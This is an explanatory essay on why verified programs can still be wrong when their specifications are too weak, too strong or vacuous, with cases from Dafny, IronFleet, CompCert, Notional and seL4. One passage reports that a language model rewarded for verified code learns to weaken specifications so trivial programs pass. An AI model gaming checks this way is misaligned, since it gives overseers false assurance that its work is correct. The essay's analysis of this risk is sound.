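# Checking that a verified program's specification says what was intended

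## What a proof of correctness leaves unchecked

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer program behaves as a precise description requires. A test checks the program's result on one input, while a proof covers every input, including those nobody thought to try. Programmers have applied formal verification to compilers, solvers for logic problems and an encryption library from Amazon Web Services.

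The program is ordinary code, and the specification is a formal, machine-readable statement of what that code must do. Somebody writes the specification from a requirement, which describes what people wanted in ordinary language ("sort this list"). The specification of a single routine usually has a precondition, which states what the routine may assume about its inputs, and a postcondition, which states what it must guarantee about its result. Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, marks preconditions with `requires` and postconditions with `ensures`.

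A proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the code meets the specification, and a verifier is a program that checks such a proof mechanically. Dafny's verifier finds much of the proof by itself. In proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, a person or another program supplies more of the steps. Either way, success has a definite meaning. Write Pre for the precondition, Post for the postcondition and f for the program. The verifier has then established that, for every input x,

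Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, f(x))

Dafny proves that whenever the input meets the precondition, the result meets the postcondition. It also proves that the code causes no runtime errors, such as a division by zero, and that it finishes, except in loops that the programmer has exempted. *Getting Started with Dafny*, the Dafny project's guide, describes this as a proof that the code matches its annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!"

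The trusted base of a proof is everything it relies on without proving: the verifier, the compiler, the runtime, the hardware, and the specification itself. A faulty specification can undo the value of a proof even when every tool works correctly, because the verifier's input does not include the requirement that the specification is meant to express, as Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *claimcheck*.

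### A sorting method, specified badly and well

Suppose the requirement is a method that sorts a list of whole numbers into ascending order. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, in *IronSpec*, use this case to show how easily a specification goes wrong. A first attempt in Dafny looks like this:

```
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |output| - 1
            ==> output[i] <= output[i+1]
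```

Here `|output|` is the length of the result, and positions count from zero. The formula requires each number to be no larger than the one after it. For the input [1,6,7,2], the right answer, [1,2,6,7], passes. The input does not appear in the formula, so [1,42,100] passes too. A method whose whole body is `return [];` passes for every input, because an empty list has no neighbouring pairs to check. Dafny correctly reports no errors for this method, as it would for a real sorting algorithm, because the method meets its specification.

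A specification is too weak when some wrong program satisfies it. The repair here is one more postcondition:

```
  ensures multiset(input) == multiset(output)
```

A multiset ignores order but counts repeats, so this line requires the output to have the same elements as the input, with the same counts. It rules out returning [] or [1,42,100] unless the input had exactly those elements. If the line compared plain sets, a program could turn [2,1,2] into [1,2] and pass. Together, the two postconditions allow exactly one output for each input, so `return [];` now fails. The specification doesn't limit running time, so a sort that took a year on a thousand numbers would still satisfy it.

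Replacing the multiset line with `ensures input == output` makes the specification too strong, so correct programs fail it. Lists, unlike multisets, are equal only when their elements are in the same order. For [1,6,7,2], the output would have to be [1,6,7,2] and also be in ascending order, so no program can meet this specification. Dafny reports that it could not prove a postcondition, but it gives much the same report when the code has a bug, or when the code is right and the prover has failed to find a proof. A developer who trusts the specification will therefore look in the wrong place first. Goldweber and colleagues describe the search that follows, through the implementation, the proof and finally the specification. The search takes time, but the error does not give false assurance.

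A specification is also too strong if its precondition excludes inputs the program ought to handle. This makes the proof easier instead of impossible, so the developer gets no warning from a failed proof. Suppose the developer, tired of the failing proof, adds a `requires` clause under which the input must already be in ascending order. A method that returns its input unchanged will then have a valid proof, even against the full, repaired postcondition, although it sorts nothing.

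A wrong program can verify if its precondition is narrow enough, as an exercise in the Dafny guide shows. The method Abs should return the absolute value of x, and its postconditions specify this correctly and completely. The reader must change the body to `y := x + 2` and find a precondition under which the method still verifies. The answer is x = −1, the only integer for which x + 2 equals the absolute value. With the body `y := x + 1`, no integer works, so the method verifies only under a precondition that no input meets, which Dafny would accept. Dafny provides some protection by making every verified caller prove that it meets the precondition, so a caller that needs the absolute value of 5 would fail to verify. Unverified code can call the method without this check.

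Milder cases produce no warning either. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) describes a binary search whose author requires a sorted array, wrongly believing that the search could otherwise go out of bounds. Dafny accepts the unnecessary precondition. The paper's other example declares a search function without a body, so Dafny assumes its postcondition without checking it. The postcondition places the returned position strictly between two given positions, which is impossible when a caller passes 0 and 1. Dafny then uses the contradiction to prove that an element of the list [42, 43] equals 45.

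A specification can also describe the wrong property altogether. Amster and colleagues discuss a Dafny method that should remove the first element of an array. Its postcondition equates the result with `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, which is everything except the last element, instead of `a[1..]`. Given [1,6,7,2], a program that meets the specification returns [1,6,7] instead of [6,7,2]. The specification therefore accepts wrong behaviour and rejects correct behaviour, and a body that drops the last element verifies against it. Amster and colleagues also have 182 Dafny examples in which requirement and specification disagree, and all 182 verify. The benchmark was designed that way, so the figure doesn't show how common such errors are in practice. The examples do confirm that successful verification cannot distinguish good specifications from bad ones.

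### Verification and validation

Software engineers have long described this gap as the difference between verification and validation. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the usual formulation to Barry Boehm in 1984. In it, verification means asking "am I building the product right?" and validation means asking "am I building the right product?" The textbook by Pezze and Young describes verification as checking that descriptions at neighbouring levels of detail agree with each other and with the code, and validation as checking for discrepancies between the specification and people's actual needs.

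The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* also separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, then lists increasingly strict ways to check the proof. In the strictest, a person writes the statement in a trusted environment, and a tool builds the submitted proof in isolation and can replay it through two independently written checkers. The documentation notes that even this check assumes the statement is free of human error. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that anyone can define a complicated formula, name it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it, without proving anything about the Riemann hypothesis. The page recommends that, when Lean's mathematics library does not already contain a theorem's statement, a Lean expert read the statement and confirm that it matches the claim.

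Testers use the word oracle for whatever supplies the right answer to compare a result with. A specification can serve as the oracle for code, but the specification itself has to be compared with somebody's intention, which exists only in a person's head or in prose. A verifier could compare the two only if the intention were formalised, and that would produce another specification for somebody to check. Goldweber and colleagues conclude that proving a specification correct is "ultimately impossible" and that matching it to intent will always be best-effort. Proofs that one specification is equivalent to another are useful, but they start from a reference that somebody has already judged to be right.

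A small request shows how little the prose settles. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, imagines a user who asks a program to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], the program could keep one copy of each number and return [1,2,3,4]. Or it could drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1,3,4]. Both are reasonable readings of the words. A language model asked for this code typically keeps one copy, and nothing in the code shows that a choice took place. If the user meant the other reading, a postcondition can record it. In Python, Lahiri writes it as two checks:

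```
all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)
all(x in result for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1)
```

The first requires everything in the result to occur exactly once in the input, so the 2 must go. The second requires everything that occurs exactly once in the input to appear in the result, so 1, 3 and 4 must stay. Together they settle the ambiguity, but the specification is still incomplete, because the list [4,3,3,1] passes both checks and contains a duplicate. The request also leaves open whether the changed order matters. Lahiri offers the formula only to separate the two readings, and a person who approved it because it does so would have approved a specification that is too weak.

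### When a language model writes all of it

Lahiri uses the example to argue for what he calls intent formalisation, the automatic translation of informal requests into specifications that a machine can check. He thinks better code generation alone will not make AI-written code reliable. Models produce code faster than people can review it, and the code looks right even when it is wrong, so careful human review is disappearing as a safeguard. Checkable specifications would replace part of that review. They range from a few tests where a request is ambiguous, through conditions that a program checks as it runs and full specifications for proof, to specialised languages from which tools generate correct code directly. As evidence for the last approach, he cites 3DGen, which translated the prose of internet standards into such a language to produce verified parsers for 20 network formats.

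I think this is a good argument with a weakness. Lahiri himself says that validating the specifications is the bottleneck, since the user is the only oracle.

The argument works only if a person can judge a specification more easily than the code. That seems true of sorting, where two short postconditions stand in for a whole algorithm. It is doubtful for Abs, whose full postconditions closely mirror its body, as the Dafny guide notes. A reader who would miss a wrong sign in one could miss it in the other. Most of the evidence so far comes from small, self-contained functions, and Lahiri himself asks what a postcondition would mean for a machine-learning pipeline.

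The difficulty grows when one model writes the specification, the code and the proof. When two people write the specification and the code separately, a misunderstanding on one side tends to make the proof fail. A model that misreads "remove duplicates" can put the same misreading into both, and the proof succeeds. *Djinnlang* (2026), a paper on a language with a model inside its compiler, notes that nothing forces a specification to be complete when one party writes it along with the implementation. Training can make matters worse. According to Amster and colleagues, a model rewarded for verified code will learn to weaken the specification unless something prevents it, so AlphaVerus, a system that generates verified code, includes a step that tries to satisfy each specification with a trivial program such as `return [];`.

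*From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) presents such a system, which turns a request in English into C code with a contract and a proof, and cautions that the proof does not show that the contract fully captures the request. According to *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), most systems of this kind validate the specification only by having a person look at it.

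Without an oracle, people can only compare the specification with other evidence of what was wanted. A reader who knows the program's purpose can look for what is missing from the formula. Examples, such as [1,6,7,2] paired with its right answer and a few wrong ones, show whether the specification accepts correct behaviour and rejects wrong behaviour. People can also compare the specification clause by clause with a second formulation, in plain English or another formal language. If users already depend on a running system, it can produce answers for any input, though its bugs will affect some of them. A published standard states the intention in a text that many people have debated, though its prose can be as ambiguous as "remove duplicates".

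## Defects found in verified distributed systems and in the CompCert compiler

People usually find specification errors by searching a finished, verified system with methods other than verification. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) did this for three systems in which computers cooperate over a network and must stay consistent when messages are lost or a machine crashes. IronFleet and Verdi keep copies of a service on several servers, using the MultiPaxos and Raft protocols respectively. Chapar stores values under keys and guarantees that a client who sees the effect of an earlier write can also see that write. IronFleet's developers verified it in Dafny, and the other two teams used Rocq, then called Coq. All three are research prototypes.

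The search took more than eight months. The researchers read the code, documentation and specifications, and noted each system's assumptions about networks, disks and software libraries. They also ran the systems under a fuzzer, a tool that automatically generates awkward inputs or conditions. It duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and made operating system calls fail. When they found a defect in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

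The researchers found 16 defects. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the clients. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. None were in the protocols, although they looked there specifically.

Most of the shim defects are ordinary programming mistakes. Verdi's developers assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, but the network can deliver a request in pieces, and a partial one crashed the server. Chapar's servers sent each other updates over UDP, which can deliver the same packet twice, and a repeated old update could overwrite a newer one. Another Verdi crash came from code generated from the verified part. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a recursive function ran out of stack memory. Verdi's proof did not cover memory use.

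Two faults in IronFleet's tools made its build program, NuBuild, report success for any program, including one that asserted `false`. The IronFleet package contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed. NuBuild missed the crash because it read Dafny's summary of results but stopped before the line that reported it.

### A guarantee missing from IronFleet

IronFleet's specification is meant to require linearizability, which means that the group of servers behaves like a single machine handling one request at a time. Fonseca and colleagues expected this to include exactly-once execution, where each request takes effect once even if several copies arrive. Copies are common because networks duplicate packets and clients resend requests that get no reply. For example, if a client asks a counter to add one, the reply gets lost, and the client asks again, a server without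 protection against duplicates adds two instead of one.

IronFleet's server removed duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. The researchers changed seven lines of the server to switch off the removal, and the altered code still verified. They then combined the specification with that of IronFleet's own counter application and proved in Dafny that a single request could leave the counter in any state. The specification was too weak to guarantee correct behaviour, which depended on code that somebody could have broken without verification failing.

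The developers confirmed the facts but disputed the word "bug". They said that linearizability, as they understood it, does not include exactly-once execution, that applications can remove duplicates themselves, and that they had known about the omission. They added a comment to the source code saying so. Fonseca and colleagues answered that applications generally expect the guarantee and will return wrong results without it. The two sides disagreed about the requirement, which nobody had written down precisely enough to settle the question. Fonseca and colleagues admit that the gap was not obvious to them at first, so a user of the library could easily miss it.

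Chapar's specification defect was an assertion that mistakenly checked the wrong value. In an example program, one client stores a photo and then a post reading "Uploaded". A second client that sees the post should also find the photo. The assertion meant to check this checked that the post was not empty, on a branch that the program enters only when the post reads "Uploaded". It could therefore never fail, even if the photo was missing. The fix replaced `post` with `photo`.

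Fonseca and colleagues also automated the search for gaps like IronFleet's. Their tool disables random pieces of the code and reports any altered version that still verifies. When they targeted three functions, it needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts respectively to rediscover the missing guarantee. The method depends on the code doing more than the specification requires. If IronFleet's programmers had forgotten duplicates in both the code and the specification, the tool would have had no duplicate handling to disable.

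### Random C programs against CompCert

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports tests of CompCert and ten other compilers using Csmith, a generator of random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled the same program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums, a method called differential testing. If two compilers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and with three or more a majority vote usually identifies which.

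Comparing the output of different compilers on Csmith's random programs only works if each program has a single correct meaning. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and 52 more unspecified, and most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding them. In three years the researchers reported more than 325 defects. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

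CompCert's wrong code came from this function, among others:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

CompCert 1.6 miscompiled a C function that returns `-1 <= (1 && x)`. In C, `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, so the function should always return 1, but the compiled code returned 0. This was one of six similar defects, all in the front end, the part of the compiler that first reads the C source. The proof did not cover the front end at the time. Partly because of reports of these defects, CompCert's main developer later extended the verified part to cover C's implicit conversions between number types.

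Two further defects concerned the specification. CompCert's proof depends on a reference semantics for the target processor, a formal definition of what each machine instruction does. For the PowerPC processor, CompCert generated an instruction that moved the stack pointer by −44,432, but the instruction stores this number in a signed 16-bit field, which cannot go below −32,768. The semantics did not include this limit, so the proof held for a processor with wider fields than the real one. CompCert's developers had left the limit out because they assumed that the assembler, the next tool in the chain, would reject numbers that were too large. The assembler did reject the number, and no wrong program came out. Goldweber and colleagues attribute two CompCert defects to underspecification, which is a fair description, though "bug" is a loose term for them.

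Apart from a handful of crashes, Csmith found no other errors in CompCert. The development version of early 2011 was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six CPU-years of trying. Every other compiler had errors in its optimising middle stage, but Csmith found none there in CompCert. This is strong evidence that CompCert correctly compiles the kinds of programs Csmith generated, but those programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamic memory. Comparing the compilers' outputs would also have missed a mistake that every compiler shared.

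Later versions of CompCert had new but milder failures, in which the compiler stopped instead of producing wrong code. In a comment on *Trust, But Verify*, a blog post by Csmith co-creator Regehr, someone who had evidently worked on CompCert recalled adding 64-bit integers to it. Csmith then found several missing cases that made the compiler's back end stop with an internal error.

### The Notional check

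In January 2022, Notional, a service for lending and borrowing at fixed rates on the Ethereum blockchain, contained both a specification error and a code error while it was holding users' money. It runs as smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move funds automatically. Borrowers must deposit collateral, and the contract adds up what each account holds before it allows a loan.

An account could switch to a special portfolio tied to one currency. According to Immunefi's *Notional Double Counting Free Collateral Bugfix Review*, an attacker could have set the portfolio to a currency such as ether, deposited the dollar-linked currency DAI, and then switched the portfolio to DAI. The code did not remove DAI from its other list of the account's currencies, so it counted the deposit twice. An attacker who deposited 100 DAI could have borrowed against 200. The person who reported the flaw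 through Immunefi, a platform that pays for such reports, showed on a copy of the blockchain that he could take all 26.2 million DAI in that market.

Notional's *Critical Bug Payout Report* says the company disabled the affected function in under an hour, lost no funds and paid a $1 million bounty. Three audit firms had reviewed the code and missed the flaw. Notional had also commissioned formal verification from Certora, which sells a verifier for smart contracts, and one check was "explicitly designed to detect this particular vulnerability". Notional says the check did not work because of human error in constructing it, and that Certora would explain the failure in its own report.

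Notional does not describe the faulty formula. Goldweber and colleagues, writing two years later, report that part of the specification was vacuous, and they call the flaw double-spending. "Double counting of collateral" is more accurate, since nobody would have spent the same coins twice. The report of vacuity is plausible and fits Notional's account, but only Goldweber and colleagues' statement supports it.

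A check is vacuous when no possible case reaches the condition it is supposed to test. Certora's *Common Pitfalls* has the simplest example:

```
rule vacuous(uint x) {
  require x != x;
  assert false;
}
```

No number differs from itself, so the verifier reports the rule as proved, as Dafny does with a precondition that no input meets.

Real cases are harder to see. In an example from Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, a rule deposits some money, transfers it to a recipient and asserts that the recipient's balance is now positive. Both steps use the same transaction details, including the amount of currency the caller attaches. The deposit requires a nonzero amount and the transfer requires zero, so the two steps can never both succeed, and the rule passes whatever the contract does.

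A tool can easily detect a vacuous rule by adding `assert false` to the end of a copy. If the copy still passes, no case reaches the end. By June 2022, a Certora white paper listed this check among the company's tools, along with a check for assertions that are always true, the kind of error Chapar had. Certora's *Checking Specifications* recommends the vacuity check but warns that it is not a good measure of coverage. A rule can reach its assertion in many cases and still test the wrong thing.

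### Where the defects went

Fonseca and colleagues suggest why verified parts are so reliable. A wrong program passes verification only if the programmer makes a mistake in the code and someone makes a mistake in the specification or verifier that hides it. The IronFleet gap hid no bug because the code was correct, but at Notional the second mistake did hide the first. The argument holds if the mistakes are independent, which is doubtful when the same person writes the code and the specification.

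The figures only partly support critics' claim that verification moves errors to places nobody checks. The 11 shim defects were in code that was never verified, and programmers make the same mistakes in ordinary network software. Only the five defects in the specifications and tools exist because of verification, and none of them made a running server return a wrong answer. They weakened the guarantee, which matters most when somebody later changes the code and relies on the verifier to catch mistakes.

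Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of defect reports from four unverified distributed systems, including ZooKeeper and Cassandra, and found 12 protocol defects. They found none in the three verified prototypes. But protocol defects made up only about 2% of the 555 sampled reports, while storage and management tools accounted for 390. Verification had worked on a notoriously difficult part of these systems, but the prototypes lacked many of the features where most of the reported defects occurred. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because large teams built the unverified systems and far more people use them.

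The study set off a short dispute on a mailing list about system safety. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, complained that a quotation from the paper misled readers by omitting that the study found no protocol defects. In the same thread, Jones (2017) replied that the comparison should be with systems checked by other techniques, and asked which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources. The study does not answer that question. Trail of Bits, a security firm that sells a service built around fuzzing, claims in *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024) that fuzzing smart contracts produces similar results to formally verifying them, with much less skill and time. Fuzzing also needs an oracle to detect anything other than crashes.

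Defenders of formal verification can also point to defects found because somebody wrote a specification. Since at least 2018, people had believed that the total of all DAI, the currency issued by the Maker protocol, always equals the total debt behind it. When Maker's team and Certora wrote this down formally, the verifier found a function that broke the equation, and the team then found a sequence of calls that would break it in practice. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that verifying critical parts of the Monad blockchain exposed defects that the language model Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. The company thinks formal verification can get very close to finding every bug, provided that the definition of correctness rules out anything people would call a bug, which is hard to ensure.

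Goldweber and colleagues (2024) found ten specification defects in six verified systems, the only later count comparable to that of Fonseca and colleagues. The higher number is not evidence that specifications got worse, because Fonseca and colleagues divided their effort among code, tools and specifications, while Goldweber and colleagues built tools to find specification defects. Neither group chose its systems at random, and each count depends on how long people searched and what they agreed to call a defect. Fonseca and colleagues' count of two specification defects would fall to one if IronFleet's developers are right, and would rise if the network assumptions behind Chapar's proof count as specification.

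These samples are too small to give a rate, but they show that experts publish verified systems with faulty specifications and that the verified code itself rarely gives wrong answers. The specification errors in IronFleet, Chapar, CompCert and Notional all allowed wrong behaviour. A specification that is too weak does not block the proof, so the error can stay in a finished system until somebody looks for it.

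## seL4: is a specification smaller and easier to audit than the code?

Developers of verified systems usually argue that a specification is shorter than the code and far shorter than the proof, so an expert can read all of it and confirm that it describes what people wanted. Goldweber and colleagues, who cite the IronFleet team among those making this argument, object that experts miss things too, and that less experienced people will write more of the specifications as verification spreads. The argument holds only if the specification is short and a careful reader can tell from it how the program will behave. seL4 is a good test case because its developers published their line counts and later tried to prove properties that a reader might have hoped to confirm by reading the specification.

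seL4 is a microkernel, a very small version of the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware. A fault there can undermine every program running above it. Programs on seL4 hold capabilities, tokens that each give the holder certain rights over memory, threads (running strands of a program) or message channels.

In 2009 seL4's developers announced a proof, checked in Isabelle, that its C code follows an abstract specification, which describes the effect of every kernel operation. A tool translated a working Haskell prototype into an executable specification, which the proof uses as an intermediate step between the abstract specification and the C code. The proof establishes refinement, which means that for every step the C code can take, the abstract specification allows a matching step.

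| Description of the kernel | Lines as written | Lines in Isabelle | Must an auditor read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | 4,900 | Yes |
| Executable specification | 5,700 (Haskell) | 13,000 | No |
| C code | 8,700 | 15,000 | Only the 1,200 lines that start the kernel |
| Proof, abstract to executable | 110,000 | 110,000 | No |
| Proof, executable to C | 55,000 | 55,000 | No |

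The counts come from *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009). The proof came to 200,000 lines, including libraries and generated parts. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, puts that at about 3,500 printed pages. With the same number of lines per page, the abstract specification would fill about 85 pages.

Klein and colleagues call the abstract specification one third the size of the C code, but they are comparing the two in Isabelle, where the C code takes 15,000 lines. The specification is 56% as long as the 8,700 lines of C that the programmers wrote. Both comparisons are fair, but the second is closer to the choice an auditor faces between reading the C and reading the specification.

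The specification is shorter mainly because it can leave choices open. The whole abstract definition of the scheduler, which decides what runs next, takes five lines. It allows the kernel to switch to any thread that is ready to run, or to the idle thread, which does no useful work. Priorities first appear in the executable specification, where the scheduler searches a queue for each priority level. The developers left them out of the abstract definition so that the kernel's scheduling policy could change later. But a scheduler that always picked the idle thread would also satisfy these five lines. The specification is therefore too weak for anyone who wants important threads to run first, and they would have to notice that priorities are missing.

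### What else the auditor has to check

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the project's proofs take for granted. The list mainly covers ways the kernel could depart from the abstract specification, and doesn't include the specification itself. Its entries include about 340 lines of ARM assembly, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, and the 1,200 lines of C that run at start-up. The proof begins once the kernel is in memory in a consistent initial state.

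Several entries concern hardware. The developers assume that the functions managing the processor's caches work and don't affect what the kernel computes. They also assume that devices able to write to memory directly are absent or well behaved, since such a device could overwrite the kernel. Anyone who adds one must also verify its driver. Virtual memory, the mechanism that separates programs from each other, complicates the kernel's own use of memory. The team proved a set of conditions under which the kernel can treat its memory as ordinary, but Isabelle didn't check that they had found every necessary condition, so the developers write that "you have to trust us" on this point.

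The 2009 paper lists 16 functions through which the kernel operates the hardware. The developers described most of these as loosely as they could, in the extreme case letting a function change its device's state arbitrarily. An auditor should welcome this looseness, because the proof then assumes less about the hardware and holds for more machines. Looseness in the description of the kernel itself, such as its scheduler, deserves distrust because the proof then guarantees less about the kernel's behavior.

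In 2009, an auditor had to read 6,700 lines, made up of the abstract specification, the start-up code and 600 lines of assembly. The whole kernel had 9,300 lines. The auditor also had to trust the C compiler and a formal definition of the C language. For some processors, the team has since used a tool to prove that the compiled binary matches the C code. An auditor must then trust that tool and a definition of the processor's instructions instead.

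People can also audit the right documents but run a kernel the proofs don't cover, because seL4 has many build options and only some combinations are verified. The project forum thread *Which code is verified?* explains that all the C code in a verified build either has a proof, has an explicit assumption or never runs, because the proof fails if anything is missing. This is an advantage over a manual review, where nobody can be sure that the reviewers opened every file, but it applies only to verified builds. In the talk *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warned users that downloading seL4 doesn't give them a verified kernel, and that isolation also depends on how they design and initialise the system on top.

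### What reading the specification did not show

seL4's developers wanted it to keep programs from interfering with each other. Yet Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, say that reading the abstract specification is not enough to convince oneself that it does. Their example has two threads that share a message channel. To find out what the first can do to the second, a reader has to consider every operation that the first can trigger. The obvious danger is a capability that gives it control of the second thread. But it can also change the second thread's status, from blocked to running, just by sending a message that the second is waiting for. A reader could work this out from the specification, but only by combining several definitions.

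The seL4 team wrote the desired properties down separately and proved that the abstract specification has them. The designer of a system groups its programs and memory under labels and writes a policy, a graph of the rights each label has over others. Integrity then means that a kernel call made for one program changes only what the policy lets that program change. By refinement, the result also holds for the C code without extra work. The proof took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of what the team thought a direct proof about the C code would need.

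This gives the auditor much less to read. To check a particular system, they have to judge the definition of integrity and the system's own policy. The policy must meet three conditions: an untrusted program may not control anything under another label, no label may hand capabilities to another, and each label must have full rights over itself. The designer must also show that the running system starts in a state that matches the policy.

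Confidentiality, which means that programs cannot learn what they have no right to read, was harder. The original scheduler let programs influence when others ran, which could leak information, so the team replaced it with one that gives groups of programs fixed turns. The proof exposed many other channels through which information could pass. Klein and colleagues don't count these as code defects, since users can close them by configuring the kernel properly, for example by switching off every interrupt except the timer's. But some of the channels surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years and knew the specification as well as anyone could. They had not found those channels by reading it.

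The scheduler's five-line definition was itself an obstacle to confidentiality. Suppose that a specification lets a program set a public variable `v1` to either 0 or 1, and that `v2` is somebody else's secret. The following code meets the specification:

```
if (v2) v1 = 0; else v1 = 1;
```

Anyone who can read `v1` can tell whether the secret is zero. If a specification leaves a visible choice open, a program can leak information through that choice and still verify. The seL4 team had to write a second version of the abstract specification without such choices and repair the existing proofs, which took 18.5 person-months, nearly as much work as the confidentiality proof itself. The theorem still doesn't cover leaks through timing.

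### Why some specifications are much shorter than others

A specification can be very short if it refers to something that already has one. seL4 has a second, faster implementation of its most common message operations, written in 287 lines of C. The team proved, in 5,913 lines, that it behaves exactly like the ordinary implementation, instead of writing an abstract specification for it. An auditor who accepts the ordinary implementation's specification therefore has no second one to read.

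Guarantees to users can also be short when users don't see most of the machinery. IronFleet's store spreads its data over many machines, but its clients should see one ordinary store, which is easy to describe. Short guarantees can still be too weak. IronFleet, for example, lacked an exactly-once guarantee.

Other projects get a short specification by specifying less. According to the 2014 paper, the verifiers of Green Hills' INTEGRITY kernel proved only that it keeps data separate, a weaker property than full correctness. Their proof was about a detailed description of the kernel, which they wrote by hand and connected to the code by informal argument. An auditor has to check that connection as well as the property, and the specification's line count doesn't include this work.

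A full description of behaviour grows with the number of things that users can see. In a file format, they can see almost everything, including the position, size and permitted values of each field. A parser contains little else, which is why tools such as 3DGen can generate one directly from the description. The same is true of a user interface, where somebody wanted each label and each response to a click.

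Compilers are a special case because their specifications have to define a programming language. CompCert's includes a definition of C, whose English-language standard runs to hundreds of pages. The essay *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* describes such definitions as very long but still far smaller than any compiler. They also don't grow when a developer adds an optimisation, and one definition can serve every compiler for the language.

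The specification of a small function is often longer than its code. Python can remove duplicates from a list with one short expression, `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`. A full specification must require that the result has the same distinct values as the input, contains no value twice, and keeps the values in the order in which they first appeared. The code is probably easier to read than the specification for anyone who knows that Python dictionaries keep their order.

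A specification's size also depends on what people count. The sorting specification in Dafny takes two lines because multisets are built into the language. The essay calls its own sorting specification, in Rocq, a long description. A reader who trusts the language's libraries can skip their definitions, but a line count that leaves out helper functions written for the project understates how much there is to audit.

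### Is a detailed specification just code?

Many programmers doubt that auditing a specification instead of the code saves effort, because a sufficiently detailed specification is itself a program. This argument is strong, since any behaviour that matters has to appear in the specification, or a program that gets it wrong will still pass. Once the specification covers all of that behaviour, the code adds only a way of doing it efficiently. For software that consists mostly of rules, such as a payroll system, efficiency is a small part of the work, so the specification would be about as long as the program. The auditor would then be looking for ordinary programming mistakes in a less familiar language. The essay concedes part of this argument, because long code has bugs and a specification in Rocq reads much like a program.

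seL4 offers some support. Its abstract specification describes operations as sequences of steps, uses 32-bit integers and fixes how programs encode their requests in binary. Its executable specification came from a real program, on which the team ran part of an existing operating system. They tested it fairly well, and the proof still found a surprising number of simple typing errors in it.

The usual argument that a specification is easier to audit than code is that it is declarative, meaning that it describes a result without saying how to produce it. A specification of sorting, for example, requires the output to be in order and to contain the same elements as the input, but it includes no sorting algorithm. seL4's abstract specification records which capability came from which as a tree, while the code keeps this record as a linked list and has to update every link correctly. The argument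 holds to the extent that the code is complicated for reasons users don't care about. An operating system kernel or a compiler has a lot of this complexity, and a payroll system has much less.

Specifications should also change less often than code, so a reader who has approved one can rely on it for longer. seL4's history partly supports this. The faster message code required new proof work mostly between the executable specification and the C, and hardly touched the abstract level. But adding a new feature, single-use capabilities for replying to messages, affected less than 5% of the code and still broke properties that the proofs relied on. Repairing them took about a person-year, 17% of the original proof effort. Definitions such as integrity can outlast both kinds of change. The team reruns its proofs after each change, so a new feature that broke integrity would show up as a failed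 proof, without anyone having to reread the whole specification.

The essay's main argument compares verification to a ratchet, because a property stays proved as long as people maintain the proof, and they can add new properties when they discover that they need them. For example, cryptographic code may have a correct specification of its output, but Paul Kocher discovered that attackers could work out secret keys from the time or power a device used, which nobody had thought to specify. A developer can then add a requirement that the code always takes the same time, and keep the earlier guarantee. This is a good reason to verify software, but it doesn't help an auditor who reads the specification before anyone has discovered the missing property.

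### What a short specification costs

seL4 allows a rough comparison of specification size with proof effort. Proving that the executable specification follows the abstract one took eight person-years. Proving that the C code follows the executable one took less than three. The team could have stopped at the executable specification and saved most of the work, but an auditor would then have had 13,000 lines of Isabelle to read, or 5,700 of Haskell, with all the queues and linked lists in them. So a more abstract specification saves the reader effort at the prover's expense. About 80% of the larger proof went into more than 150 invariants, statements that stay true throughout the kernel's operation, such as that only the idle thread is ever in the idle state. An auditor can mostly ignore these, since Isabelle checks that each operation preserves them.

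The abstract specification took about four person-months to write. The first stage of the proof then led to some 300 changes in it and 200 in the executable specification. About half of these 500 changes related to errors in the design or its algorithms, and the team made the rest to simplify the proof. Proving the C code correct led to 34 more changes across the two specifications, to show users limits the kernel already had, such as the largest identifier it can give to a program's memory. The 4,900-line abstract specification thus needed a lot of correction after competent people had written it, though these numbers don't give a defect rate.

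Those corrections came from people who spent years comparing the specification with a working design. A language model that writes the specification, the code and the proof may make similar corrections, but the proof can succeed without anyone understanding them. An auditor who receives 4,900 lines of specification from a model has as much to read as seL4's auditors, but no team to explain why the specified scheduler has no priorities.

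## How reliably people judge a specification

An auditor who reads a specification instead of the code has to work out which behaviours it allows. seL4's developers missed some consequences of their own 4,900-line specification. People also misjudge much shorter specifications. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory asked 62 people to judge specifications of 17 to 49 symbols, and the average participant judged fewer than half of them correctly.

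### Judging the rules of a game

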